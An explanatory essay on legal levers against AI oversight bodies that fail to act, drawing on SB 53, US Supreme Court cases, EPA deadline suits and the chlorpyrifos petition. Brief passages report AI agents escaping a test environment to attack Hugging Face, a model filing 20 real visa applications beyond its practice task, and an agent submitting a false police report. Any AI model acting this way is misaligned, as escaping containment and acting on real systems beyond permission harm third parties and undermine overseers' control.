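# Holding AI oversight bodies accountable when they fail to act

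## What oversight bodies owe to people who report AI hazards

An oversight body is a public body that supervises or tests artificial intelligence. Some are regulators with legal powers. Others are safety institutes, which study and test AI models but cannot issue orders. People send these bodies hazard reports, which allege that an AI system or model may cause harm or break the law. When a body never answers, answers late, refuses to act, or closes the file without looking into it, the sender's options depend largely on whether the legislature gave the body a duty to deal with the report, a power to deal with it, or neither.

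In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a developer to follow a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into the millions of dollars if the state investigated and confirmed the allegation. The attorney general's office replied in general terms that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

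Suppose the group sent the same allegation to every office that might take an interest. The California attorney general has the power to act on it and can choose when to do so. The office did sue OpenAI over a different incident. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of letting hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escape a test environment in July 2026 and attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

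California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is a second place where people might report hazards. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". But under the text of SB 53, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, the office "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, so it doesn't have to review the public's. It's also not obvious that a company breaking its safety plan would count as a critical safety incident.

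The duty also has a gap. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Unless OpenAI filed a report anyway, the office had no developer report that it was required to review. Outsiders will struggle to check, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences any of these reports will have.

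Someone could send the allegation to the federal safety institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). NIST's page on CAISSI describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of their models. It lists no enforcement power and no way for the public to complain. Someone at CAISSI might read the allegation with interest and pass it on, but if they deleted it, the sender would have no obvious legal claim.

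### Who the oversight bodies are

The bodies that recur in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are these:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products.
- National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems in each member state. They can get access to documentation, data sets and source code, and can impose penalties.
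- UK regulators, such as the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom, apply their existing powers to AI.
- US regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), do the same, as do state attorneys general.
- CAISSI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, a research organisation inside a government department, test models and inform policy.

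Of these bodies, the market surveillance authorities accept complaints from the widest range of people. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page invites complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. Formal complaints to the AI Office are more restricted. But complainants may have trouble finding out how to contact the right authority. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, yet in April 2026 the Commission's list named a contact point for only eight of the 27, and three of those were provisional.

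A person who reports an AI hazard may also have no infringement to complain about yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that EU lawmakers have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Someone who reports a dangerous system before then has to find another rule that its maker has already broken.

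### Ways to respond to inaction

Courts treat different kinds of inaction differently. A refusal is a decision with a date and often reasons, so a court has something to examine, whereas silence gives it very little. Delay is hard to challenge because the body can always say it is still working on the matter. A body that closes a report unread may appear to have considered it, and the person who sent it may never learn otherwise.

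The main levers against inaction are:

- A citizen suit, a lawsuit that a statute lets private people bring to enforce it, against a violator or against the agency. In a deadline suit, a kind of citizen suit, the plaintiff asks a court to make an agency do something by a date that the statute set and the agency missed.
- A rulemaking petition, a formal request that an agency make, change or repeal a rule. It concerns a whole class of conduct, so it suits someone who thinks the rules themselves are inadequate.
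- A complaint right, a right in a statute to report an infringement to a regulator. Some complaint rights include a right to an answer and some do not. A super-complaint comes from a group that the government designated in advance, and the regulator must answer it within a fixed time.
- A complaint to an ombudsman, an independent official, usually answerable to a parliament, who investigates bad administration. Ombudsmen recommend remedies but normally cannot order them.
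- Judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body acted, or failed to act, lawfully. In a case about delay, the court may have to decide whether the body has taken unreasonably long. If the challenger wins, the court can issue a mandamus, an order telling the body to perform its duty.

Anyone who goes to court also needs standing, a stake in the dispute that the court will recognise. This is a serious obstacle in cases about AI hazards, since a person who fears a future accident may have no injury to show.

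### Duty and discretion in two Supreme Court cases

A duty is something the law requires a body to do, and discretion is a choice the law leaves to the body. Two US Supreme Court rulings largely define the difference for federal agencies. Both interpret the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court. The distinctions they draw are useful well beyond federal law, though the rulings don't govern a California office applying SB 53 or any body in Europe.

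The U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) began with prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical use, but the prisoners argued that nobody had tested them for executions and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prison administrators, adopt procedures for seizing the drugs, and recommend prosecutions. The commissioner refused because he thought the agency's jurisdiction was unclear. He added that he would refuse even if it were clear, because the agency generally pursued such cases only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

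An appeals court ordered the FDA to "fulfill its statutory function", but the Supreme Court reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act bars courts from reviewing decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice William Rehnquist, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that courts should presume this covers an agency's refusal to enforce. His reasons were mostly practical. An agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether its staff would do more good on another case, whether it would win, and whether it has the resources to pursue the case at all. It knows far more about these things than a judge does. Rehnquist added that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act, and that when it does act, a court has something to review. He also compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which US courts have long left to the executive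 branch.

The presumption does not hold where Congress has written guidelines for enforcement into the statute. Rehnquist's example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member had complained about a union election. Under the labour statute, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" such a complaint and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue, so the courts could review the Secretary's refusal to sue. The drug statute, by contrast, only "authorized" investigations. "Shall review" and "may review" in SB 53 differ in the same way.

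The Court also left open cases where an agency refuses to act only because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that it lacks jurisdiction, where it adopts a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities, or where its refusal violates someone's constitutional rights. *Heckler* did not cover refusals to make a rule, which is one reason to file a rulemaking petition rather than ask for action against a particular company. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, offered several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce.

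These exceptions can be hard to use. In a case described in a U.S. Department of Justice brief, people had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take enforcement action. The appeals court dismissed the case because it found no adequate standard in either the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's own regulations. It also rejected the argument that the commission had abdicated its responsibilities. The law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question* finds that the Supreme Court has sent mixed signals. The Court has described enforcement discretion as absolute and severely limited standing to challenge inaction, but it has also indicated that agencies cannot simply disregard their statutory responsibilities.

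Unlike *Heckler*, in which an agency had refused to act, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned an agency that critics said had not done enough. The Bureau of Land Management had to manage certain tracts in Utah "so as not to impair" their suitability for wilderness protection until Congress decided whether to protect them. Environmental groups argued that the bureau was failing to stop off-road vehicles from damaging the land. They sued under a provision of the APA that requires courts to compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

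The Court ruled unanimously against the groups. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The statute required the bureau to preserve the land but gave it a great deal of discretion over how to do so, and nothing in it clearly required a total ban on off-road vehicles. The groups also cited a land use plan in which the bureau said it would monitor one area, but the Court read that as a nonbinding statement of priorities.

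Scalia's example of an enforceable duty was a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations. If the commission missed the deadline, a court could order it to issue regulations promptly, but could not dictate their content. He added in a footnote that a delay cannot be unreasonable if the law never required the action.

Under this test, a court could hardly enforce a duty to "protect the public from dangerous AI", but could easily enforce a duty to publish a summary of incidents every January. This seems backwards, since the public cares about the broad duty. Konrad's *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* criticises the Court for reading the provision so narrowly. Scalia had argued that a judge who ordered an agency to meet a broad goal would then have to decide whether it had done so, and would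 end up managing the agency day to day.

A clear duty may not help the person it is meant to protect. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. Their example is a North Carolina state framework that directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency doesn't give notice, it has failed in its duty, but the person it should have notified can't enforce the framework.

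### How the levers go wrong

A public body is captured when it is steered away from the public's interests and towards those of the groups it oversees or another organised group. Suspicion of capture is a common reason for wanting levers that outsiders control. For example, NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The government set out this mandate openly, so it isn't proof of capture, but it's easy to see why a critic of the industry would want someone else to be able to insist on an answer. The levers can also become a means of capture if only well-funded groups can afford to use them and the agency spends its time on whatever those groups bring.

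Strategic litigation is a neutral term for lawsuits that people bring to change policy, set a precedent or delay an opponent, not only to resolve the dispute at hand. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. The headline of AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) indicates how ambitious the suit is. The groups are suing without waiting for an oversight body to act.

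Docket flooding is the filing of so many submissions, in good or bad faith, that a body cannot find or handle the ones that matter. The usual defence is triage, in which the body sorts reports by published criteria and investigates only some of them. AI makes flooding easier, and may cause it without anyone intending to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The complaint from Platkin LLP mentions another AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Twenty forms are too few to count as flooding, and neither agency oversees AI, but an inbox for hazard reports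 would be just as exposed to such filings.

### Should outsiders be able to force a response?

The best argument for leaving priorities to the agency is that it can see all the reports it receives, while a judge sees one case. An order to investigate one report takes staff away from others, and the people who sue are not necessarily those in most danger. The problem is worse where expertise is scarce, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical knowledge and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. The U.S. Supreme Court also predicted in *Norton* that agencies would react to enforceable plans by writing vaguer ones. A regulator sued over a promise to answer every report within a month would probably stop making such promises. Legislators who want an agency to investigate every complaint can write "shall" into the statute, as Congress did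 for complaints about union elections.

The best argument for letting outsiders compel an oversight body to act is in Justice Thurgood Marshall's separate opinion in *Heckler*. Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, because it had credibly explained that it had more pressing problems than a practice that affected around 200 people. But he objected to the U.S. Supreme Court's presumption that courts should not review an agency's reasons for refusing to act. Under that presumption, a refusal could escape review even if the claim of scarce resources was a sham, an official acted out of spite, or nobody had read the request. He also found the comparison with prosecutors weak. A prosecutor decides whether to punish something that has already happened, whereas someone who asks for safe drugs or a safe nuclear plant wants to prevent an injury, as do most people who report hazards.

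A company can usually go to court when a regulator acts against it, but under *Heckler* the public usually can't when the regulator does nothing. An official who wants to avoid litigation therefore has a reason not to act.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Marshall would have had courts defer to any honest decision about resources, and Rehnquist accepted that Congress could let courts review any refusal to act. Their remaining disagreement is mostly over two factual questions, and neither opinion has figures on them: how much staff time an agency would spend giving reasons and defending them in court, and how often agencies cite other priorities to hide something worse.

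## Lawsuits over missed deadlines at the US Environmental Protection Agency

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has allowed citizen suits against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act, and many of these suits are over missed deadlines. They provide some of the evidence that the opinions in *Heckler* lacked about what happens when the public can compel an agency to act.

### How a deadline suit works

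Section 304 of the Act covers two kinds of citizen suit. Section 304(a)(1), which OpenJurist's *42 USC 7604* reproduces, lets anyone sue a polluter that is breaking an emission limit. Section 304(a)(2) lets anyone sue the head of EPA, the Administrator, for failing to perform a duty that is "not discretionary". A deadline suit under section 304(a)(2) usually goes like this:

1. EPA misses a date that the Act sets. For example, the Act requires EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years and most of its standards for toxic pollutants every eight. The duty has to be clear from the statute. A Department of Justice brief collects rulings from the 1970s and 1980s in which courts demanded a "clear-cut" duty. In an ozone case on FindLaw, three environmental groups lost because the court found the Act ambiguous about whether EPA had to issue the rules they wanted.
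2. Someone sends EPA a notice of intent to sue, which identifies the provision and what EPA failed to do, and then waits 60 days. (Where the Act sets no date, people can sue over unreasonable delay. According to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile, Congress added that option in 1990, with a wait of 180 days.)
3. If EPA still hasn't acted, the person sues in a federal district court. EPA rarely has much of a defence, since everyone can see that the date has passed. In GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, officials said that often the only dispute was over the new date.
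4. The two sides usually settle. Many settlements take the form of a consent decree, an agreement that the judge enters as a court order. If EPA breaks it, the judge can hold the agency in contempt. Before a Clean Air Act settlement becomes final, EPA must publish the draft and give outsiders a chance to comment. The six other major environmental statutes that allow deadline suits have no such requirement.
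5. Successful plaintiffs can recover legal fees. GAO testimony to Congress explains that the money comes from EPA's own budget or from a Treasury fund that pays judgments against the government. The fees matter a lot, because nobody wins damages in a deadline suit.

### The suit over mercury from power plants

Mercury is a neurotoxin that builds up in fish and is especially dangerous to pregnant women and young children. In December 2000 EPA listed coal- and oil-fired power plants as a source of toxic pollution, which gave it two years to issue limits based on what the cleanest plants already achieved. It missed that deadline, and in 2005 it took the plants off the list and set up a market in mercury permits instead. A federal appeals court struck down both actions in February 2008. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules EPA Violated the Law by Evading Required Power Plant Mercury* quotes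 John Suttles, a lawyer for several health groups, who expected EPA to "get back to the business of protecting people's health".

Ten months later there were still no limits. On 18 December 2008 the American Nurses Association and 11 other health and environmental groups sued. The case is usually called *American Nurses Association v. Jackson*, after the Administrator who took office the following month.

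EPA settled within a year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2009) required it to sign proposed limits by 16 March 2011 and final limits by 16 November 2011. EPA kept any other discretion the Act gave it.

A group representing the power companies had joined the case as a defendant, but neither EPA nor the plaintiffs told it about the settlement talks. The group objected that the schedule was too fast. It also wanted the decree to require only "final agency action", which would have left EPA free to decide against limits. In *American Nurses Association v. Johnson* (2010), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia expressed concern that the parties had left the companies out, but she approved the decree. She reasoned that a party who joins a case can object to a settlement between the others but can't veto it. EPA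 could ask for more time if the schedule proved too tight, and the companies could challenge the rule if haste made it a bad one.

EPA asked for an extension of only 30 days. According to the *Stipulation* (2011) on the extension, the limits were by then nine years overdue. EPA published them on 16 February 2012 as the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a little over three years after the groups sued.

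The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program has tracked the rule's later history. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that EPA should have considered costs before deciding whether to regulate power plants, but the limits stayed in force while EPA did the analysis. By 2018 power companies' trade associations were asking EPA to keep the rule because the plants had already installed the controls. In 2020 the first Trump administration withdrew the finding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary" but kept the limits. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023 and tightened the limits in 2024.

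The second Trump administration then exempted dozens of coal-fired units from the tighter limits for two years, and it repealed those limits in February 2026. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) justifies the repeal mainly by arguing that the 2024 changes cost too much for what they achieved, and that some plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, could not meet their new mercury limit. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports EPA's estimates that the repeal will raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030 and 2035 and save power companies $670 million over ten years. EPA put no dollar value on the harm to health.

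Non-profit groups challenged the repeal in court in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue States Join Challenge to EPA Power Plant Emissions Rule* (2026) reports that a "group of 21 attorneys" from Democratic-led states and localities did too. In May the non-profits asked the court to pause the case for six months so that EPA could reconsider, and EPA opposed the pause.

The 2012 limits, which came out of the deadline suit, have therefore survived a loss in the Supreme Court and three changes of president. It's hard to say how much the suit contributed, because the appeals court had already ruled against EPA and the new Administrator accepted that she had to issue limits. As best I can tell from the decree, the suit mostly determined when the limits arrived. The timing still matters, because the alternative was another few years of mercury emissions.

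### The "sue and settle" dispute

Critics accuse EPA of colluding with the groups that sue it, a practice they call "sue and settle". They say officials who want a new rule let a friendly environmental group sue, agree on terms both sides like, and then tell everyone else that the court requires the rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Debunks Republicans' 'Sue and Settle' Myth*, which takes the opposite view, reports that Thomas Donohue, then president of the US Chamber of Commerce, urged Congress to stop the practice. In 2013 Scott Pruitt, then Oklahoma's attorney general, and 11 other attorneys general sued EPA for allegedly encouraging such lawsuits. High Country News reports that a judge quickly dismissed the case.

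Members of Congress asked GAO to look into the matter. It examined the 32 major rules (mostly rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) that EPA issued between 31 May 2008 and 1 June 2013. Sorting GAO's list by statute gives the following:

| How the rule came about | Clean Air Act | Other statutes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a settlement in a deadline suit | 9 | 0 | 9 |
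| After a court order in a deadline suit | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No deadline suit | 13 | 5 | 18 |

The nine rules in the top row came from seven settlements, none of which specified what a rule would contain. Two settlements set a date for issuing a rule. The other five set a date by which EPA had to either issue a rule or formally decide that it didn't need one. EPA later negotiated extensions in five of the seven cases. The most controversial draft settlement drew 19 public comments, one drew none, and no comment persuaded EPA to withdraw from a settlement.

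A 1986 Justice Department policy helps explain why the settlements set only dates. Government lawyers need approval from one of the department's most senior officials before they agree to require an agency to do something the law leaves to its discretion. EPA and Justice Department officials knew of only one exception for EPA, a 2008 settlement about water quality in which the agency agreed to carry out two extra studies.

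This is fairly good evidence that plaintiffs don't write the rules, though GAO had to rely on EPA to identify which rules had followed settlements, because nobody kept a database. The mercury decree, one of the seven, comes closest to what the critics describe. The parties negotiated it without the power companies, and it committed EPA to issuing limits when the companies wanted the agency to leave open whether to issue them. The companies were still able to challenge the rule itself, and they won on the question of cost.

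Pruitt became EPA Administrator in 2017 and issued a directive against "sue and settle" that October. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Announces New Policy Regarding "Sue and Settle"* (2017), EPA would no longer agree to enforceable deadlines in settlements, or promise actions that the law left to its discretion. The directive couldn't remove the deadlines in the Act, so a group that EPA refused to settle with could still ask a judge to set a date for EPA to act.

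EPA revoked the directive in March 2022. *EPA revokes Trump-era 'sue and settle' memo* (Brugger, 2022) quotes the agency's general counsel calling the directive "grounded in incorrect facts and flawed legal reasoning". The replacement kept some of the emphasis on openness. E&E News reports that EPA promised to post notices of intent to sue, complaints and proposed settlements online.

EPA has continued to settle deadline suits in Trump's second term. PolicyRisk's *EPA Agrees to Deadlines in California Air Pollution Suit* (2026) describes a proposed settlement over a missed deadline to check particle pollution in the San Joaquin Valley. In another case, environmental groups agreed to let EPA postpone a decision on nitrogen oxides from 2028 to 2029, after Trump leaves office, according to E&E News' *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor*. The groups presumably expect a better rule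 from the next president. If so, a settlement that changes only a date can still affect a rule's content by changing which administration writes it.

Concern about collusion no longer comes only from industry. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Erosion of DOJ Settlement Norms and Implications for Environmental Law* (2026) examines how the current administration uses settlements to advance its policy, and considers how this practice may spread to environmental law.

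### Do litigants set EPA's priorities?

A more serious objection is that deadline suits let private groups decide what EPA works on. Yeatman (2014) argues that EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it has the resources to perform, and that nearly all deadline suits come from national environmental organisations. Since EPA can't meet every deadline, the groups that sue choose which ones it meets.

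GAO concluded that the effect on priorities was "limited", because officials said that suits changed the timing and order of rules but not which rules EPA issued. That seems too generous to the suits' defenders. Half of the major Clean Air Act rules in the table followed a deadline suit, as did 27 of the 28 eight-yearly reviews that EPA had completed in its toxic air pollutants programme by October 2014. Another 57 reviews were overdue, so many that setting their order also determines which ones happen this decade.

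The lawsuits did not eliminate the backlog. A 2011 settlement covered 27 overdue standards for toxic pollutants and took up most of the resources available for reviewing such standards. EPA still missed some of its deadlines and had to negotiate extensions. In September 2013 it received a notice about 43 more overdue standards.

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats control over timing as a way to control agencies, like control over their budgets or appointments. It also discusses how deadlines can shift an agency's effort towards the work that has them. On this view, Congress deserves much of the blame for distorted priorities, since it writes the deadlines and sets the agency's budget. But litigants still choose which missed deadlines to sue over, and federal agencies have missed more than 1,400, according to Mastrodimos (2023).

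In the national air quality standards programme, at least, deadline suits made EPA do work it had neglected, rather than displacing a carefully planned set of priorities. The Act required EPA to review the standards every five years, but before 2003 it did not review them on any regular cycle. Four suits then led it to review the standards for all six of the main pollutants, which produced seven rules, the last in April 2012. Officials told GAO that after this experience they were trying to keep to the five-year cycle, though by September 2014 they had already missed two more deadlines.

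Delay can hurt companies as well. Wu (2025) points out that they have to plan around decisions an agency may or may not make.

A legislature that wants to allow lawsuits over missed deadlines in AI oversight could avoid much of the problem by setting only a few deadlines and funding the oversight body to meet them. If it sets dozens, the best-funded litigants will probably choose which ones to enforce.

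### Suits against polluters and public enforcement

Suits under section 304(a)(1), in which people sue polluters directly, raise a different concern, which is that the government may do less enforcement if private groups take it on. Langpap and Shimshack (2010) tested this in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*. Badly polluted places may attract both private suits and government attention, which would make a simple comparison misleading. So they used differences connected with the courts, which affect how often people sue but shouldn't otherwise affect what regulators do. They found that private suits led to more government monitoring but significantly fewer government penalties.

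Regulators may have thought it a waste to punish a company that was already in court. If so, the public didn't lose much. But if a private group settles cheaply, the polluter could end up better off than if nobody had sued. The finding also doesn't apply to deadline suits, where the agency is the defendant and no private group is enforcing the law in its place.

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that only 18% of environmental citizen suits over 16 years were against private entities, while challenges to major policies dominated. Suits against polluters may matter more when the government enforces less. PEER's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions defeat devices* counts 15 consent decrees against polluters in the first year of Trump's second term, down from 71 in Biden's first year.

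The current EPA also wants fewer private suits. Duane Morris' *EPA's "Compliance First" Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits* quotes an EPA memorandum directing officials to "act swiftly to limit" citizen suits the agency considers abusive. EPA can limit these suits by bringing its own cases, because a citizen suit generally can't go ahead if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation. A weak government case could therefore protect a company from a stronger private one. Any AI statute that copied this bar would carry the same risk.

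### Standing and the *Lujan* case

Section 304 allows "any person" to sue, but the Constitution limits who can. The leading case is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that could harm endangered species, and the government had decided this didn't apply to projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued under the statute's citizen-suit provision. Two of its members said they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where US-backed projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and that they hoped to go back and see the animals.

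The Supreme Court ruled that the group lacked standing. Justice Scalia wrote that a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court can remedy the injury. The two members had not shown an imminent injury because they intended to go back "some day" but had no definite plans. Scalia also wrote that Congress could not create standing by giving everyone a right to see the government obey the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote Scalia needed for part of the opinion, added that Congress can recognise new kinds of injury if it identifies them and says who suffers them.

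Groups that sue over air pollution can usually meet this test by finding a member who lives downwind of a power plant. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a much harder time, because the injury hasn't happened, nobody knows when it would, and it might depend on the choices of a developer, a user and perhaps someone who steals the model. A court might also doubt that one more rule from an oversight body would prevent it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reports in its headline that lawyers urge caution about suing before a disaster happens.

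Injury would be easier to show in some AI cases. OpenAI's agents have already injured Hugging Face, although the company would still have to connect that injury to an oversight body's failure to act. A risk can also count as an injury if the plaintiff can give a believable estimate of its size. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted an estimate that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer because of an EPA rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. Expert estimates of deaths from advanced AI differ so widely that a judge may not trust any of them.

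A duty to publish may be the most promising one to enforce. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters had standing to sue because they couldn't get information that, as they read the law, a political group had to disclose. They had standing even though millions of other voters also lacked the information. If Congress required an oversight body to publish the AI incidents it learned about, someone who needed that information could claim its absence as an injury without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

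### Who can enforce US AI statutes

California's SB 53 has nothing like section 304. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for civil penalties under SB 53. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but the law doesn't let members of the public sue developers, or let anyone sue Cal OES or the attorney general for inaction.

Under general state law, California courts can still issue a writ of mandate, the state's version of mandamus, to make an official perform a clear duty. *Lujan* doesn't bind these courts, and they often relax the personal-stake requirement when someone sues to enforce a public duty. If Cal OES failed to publish its yearly summary of incidents, a resident would have a reasonable chance of getting a court order to publish it. The resident could not force the office to review a hazard report from the public or make the attorney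 general sue, because the law leaves both decisions to the officials' discretion.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on the most advanced AI models, also leaves enforcement to the state attorney general and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. New York has its own procedure for ordering officials to perform clear duties, so a challenger there would also first have to identify a specific duty.

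The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let individuals sue AI developers over harmful products, but it doesn't provide for suits against regulators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal the same year, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. Courts enforce deadlines like this against EPA, but the bill as introduced has no citizen-suit provision.

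GAO notes that two federal pesticide laws have no citizen-suit provision, but that people can still sue over inaction under the Administrative Procedure Act. Someone could try the same if the Department of Energy missed its 90-day deadline, though they would need standing and couldn't use section 304 to recover their legal fees.

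## The chlorpyrifos petition and how US courts judge agency delay

Deadline suits only help people whose requests have a deadline, and most requests to US agencies don't. Someone who has waited years for an answer can instead sue for unreasonable delay under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to finish their work "within a reasonable time". If the delay is bad enough, a court can issue a writ of mandamus ordering the agency to act. Two environmental groups used this route for a decade to get an answer from EPA about chlorpyrifos, an insecticide.

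### Eight years without an answer

The insecticide chlorpyrifos disrupts an enzyme that the nervous systems of both insects and people need. US farmers have used it since 1965. EPA sets "tolerances" for it, the largest residues that may legally remain on each food. By law, EPA may leave a tolerance in effect only if it determines that the tolerance is safe, meaning there is "a reasonable certainty" of no harm. Manufacturers agreed in 2000 to end nearly all household uses, and in 2006 EPA found the remaining tolerances safe.

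On 12 September 2007 the Natural Resources Defense Council and Pesticide Action Network North America petitioned EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance. They cited experiments on rats and mice, and a Columbia University study that followed children from before birth. Over the years that study linked exposure in the womb to lower scores on motor and mental tests at age three and lower IQ at seven. Within a year of the petition, EPA scientists had preliminarily concluded that chlorpyrifos "likely played a role" in the harms that this and two similar studies had found, but EPA did not answer the petition.

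The groups sued in New York in July 2010 and put the case on hold when EPA promised an answer by November 2011. EPA missed that date. A list of filings kept by the Center for Agricultural and Shale Law at Penn State records later promises for December 2012 and the end of 2013, which EPA also missed. In April 2012, after the first missed date, the groups asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, for a writ of mandamus to compel EPA to respond. Three months later EPA answered six of their ten claims, denying all six. The court denied the groups' request in July 2013 because EPA now had a "concrete timeline" for finishing by February 2014.

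EPA missed its February 2014 date too, and the groups went back to court that September, this time successfully. McKeown (2015), writing for a unanimous panel in *In re Pesticide Action Network North America*, called the delay "egregious" and gave EPA until 31 October 2015.

### The six factors

McKeown used a test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*. In that case a consumer group wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether the phone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, set out six factors for judging delay. They apply to the chlorpyrifos petition as follows:

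1. **A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.** In 2013 the Ninth Circuit accepted a wait of nearly six years because the science was complex and an answer seemed close. By August 2015 the wait was nearly eight years. When the judges asked for a date, EPA offered only a plan to propose a rule by April 2016, and added that it might not need one. McKeown put this factor first.
2. **Any timetable that Congress has set can define what is reasonable.** This did little for the groups. The statute lists what EPA can do with a petition after "due consideration", but doesn't give a date by which it has to choose.
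3. **Delay is less tolerable when health is at stake than in economic regulation.** In 2013 this counted for less than one might expect, because nearly everything EPA does concerns health and it had certified chlorpyrifos as safe in 2006. By 2015 EPA itself was reporting that the threat to drinking water might justify a nationwide ban.
4. **The court should consider the effect on work of higher or competing priority.** This favoured EPA in 2013. In 2015 McKeown acknowledged that EPA had competing interests to juggle, but did not identify any project that an order would set back.
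5. **The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.** Those most at risk were infants and children, including those exposed before birth. McKeown found that EPA had no acceptable justification for the harm to these interests. In a health case this factor overlaps heavily with the third.
6. **The court doesn't need to find any impropriety.** The groups alleged none. McKeown still noted EPA's long record of missing its own deadlines.

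The test doesn't assign weights to the factors, so judges have a lot of discretion. The same court applied it to the same petition twice in about two years and reached opposite results. By the second ruling, the wait had grown longer, the judges no longer believed EPA's dates, and EPA's own scientists had strengthened the case against the chemical. When an agency investigates a hazard, it produces evidence that its delay is unreasonable, which gives it an incentive not to investigate.

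### From refusal to ban and back

McKeown's order let EPA choose between a final answer and a proposed rule to revoke the tolerances. EPA published a proposed rule on 6 November 2015. A proposal isn't final, so in December the court set a new deadline of 30 December 2016 for final action.

The following June, EPA asked for six more months. The Ninth Circuit rejected its argument that two unfinished studies were an extraordinary circumstance, and called the request another variation on nine years of missed deadlines (*In re Pesticide Action Network N. Am.*, 2016). The court still gave EPA a final three-month extension, to 31 March 2017.

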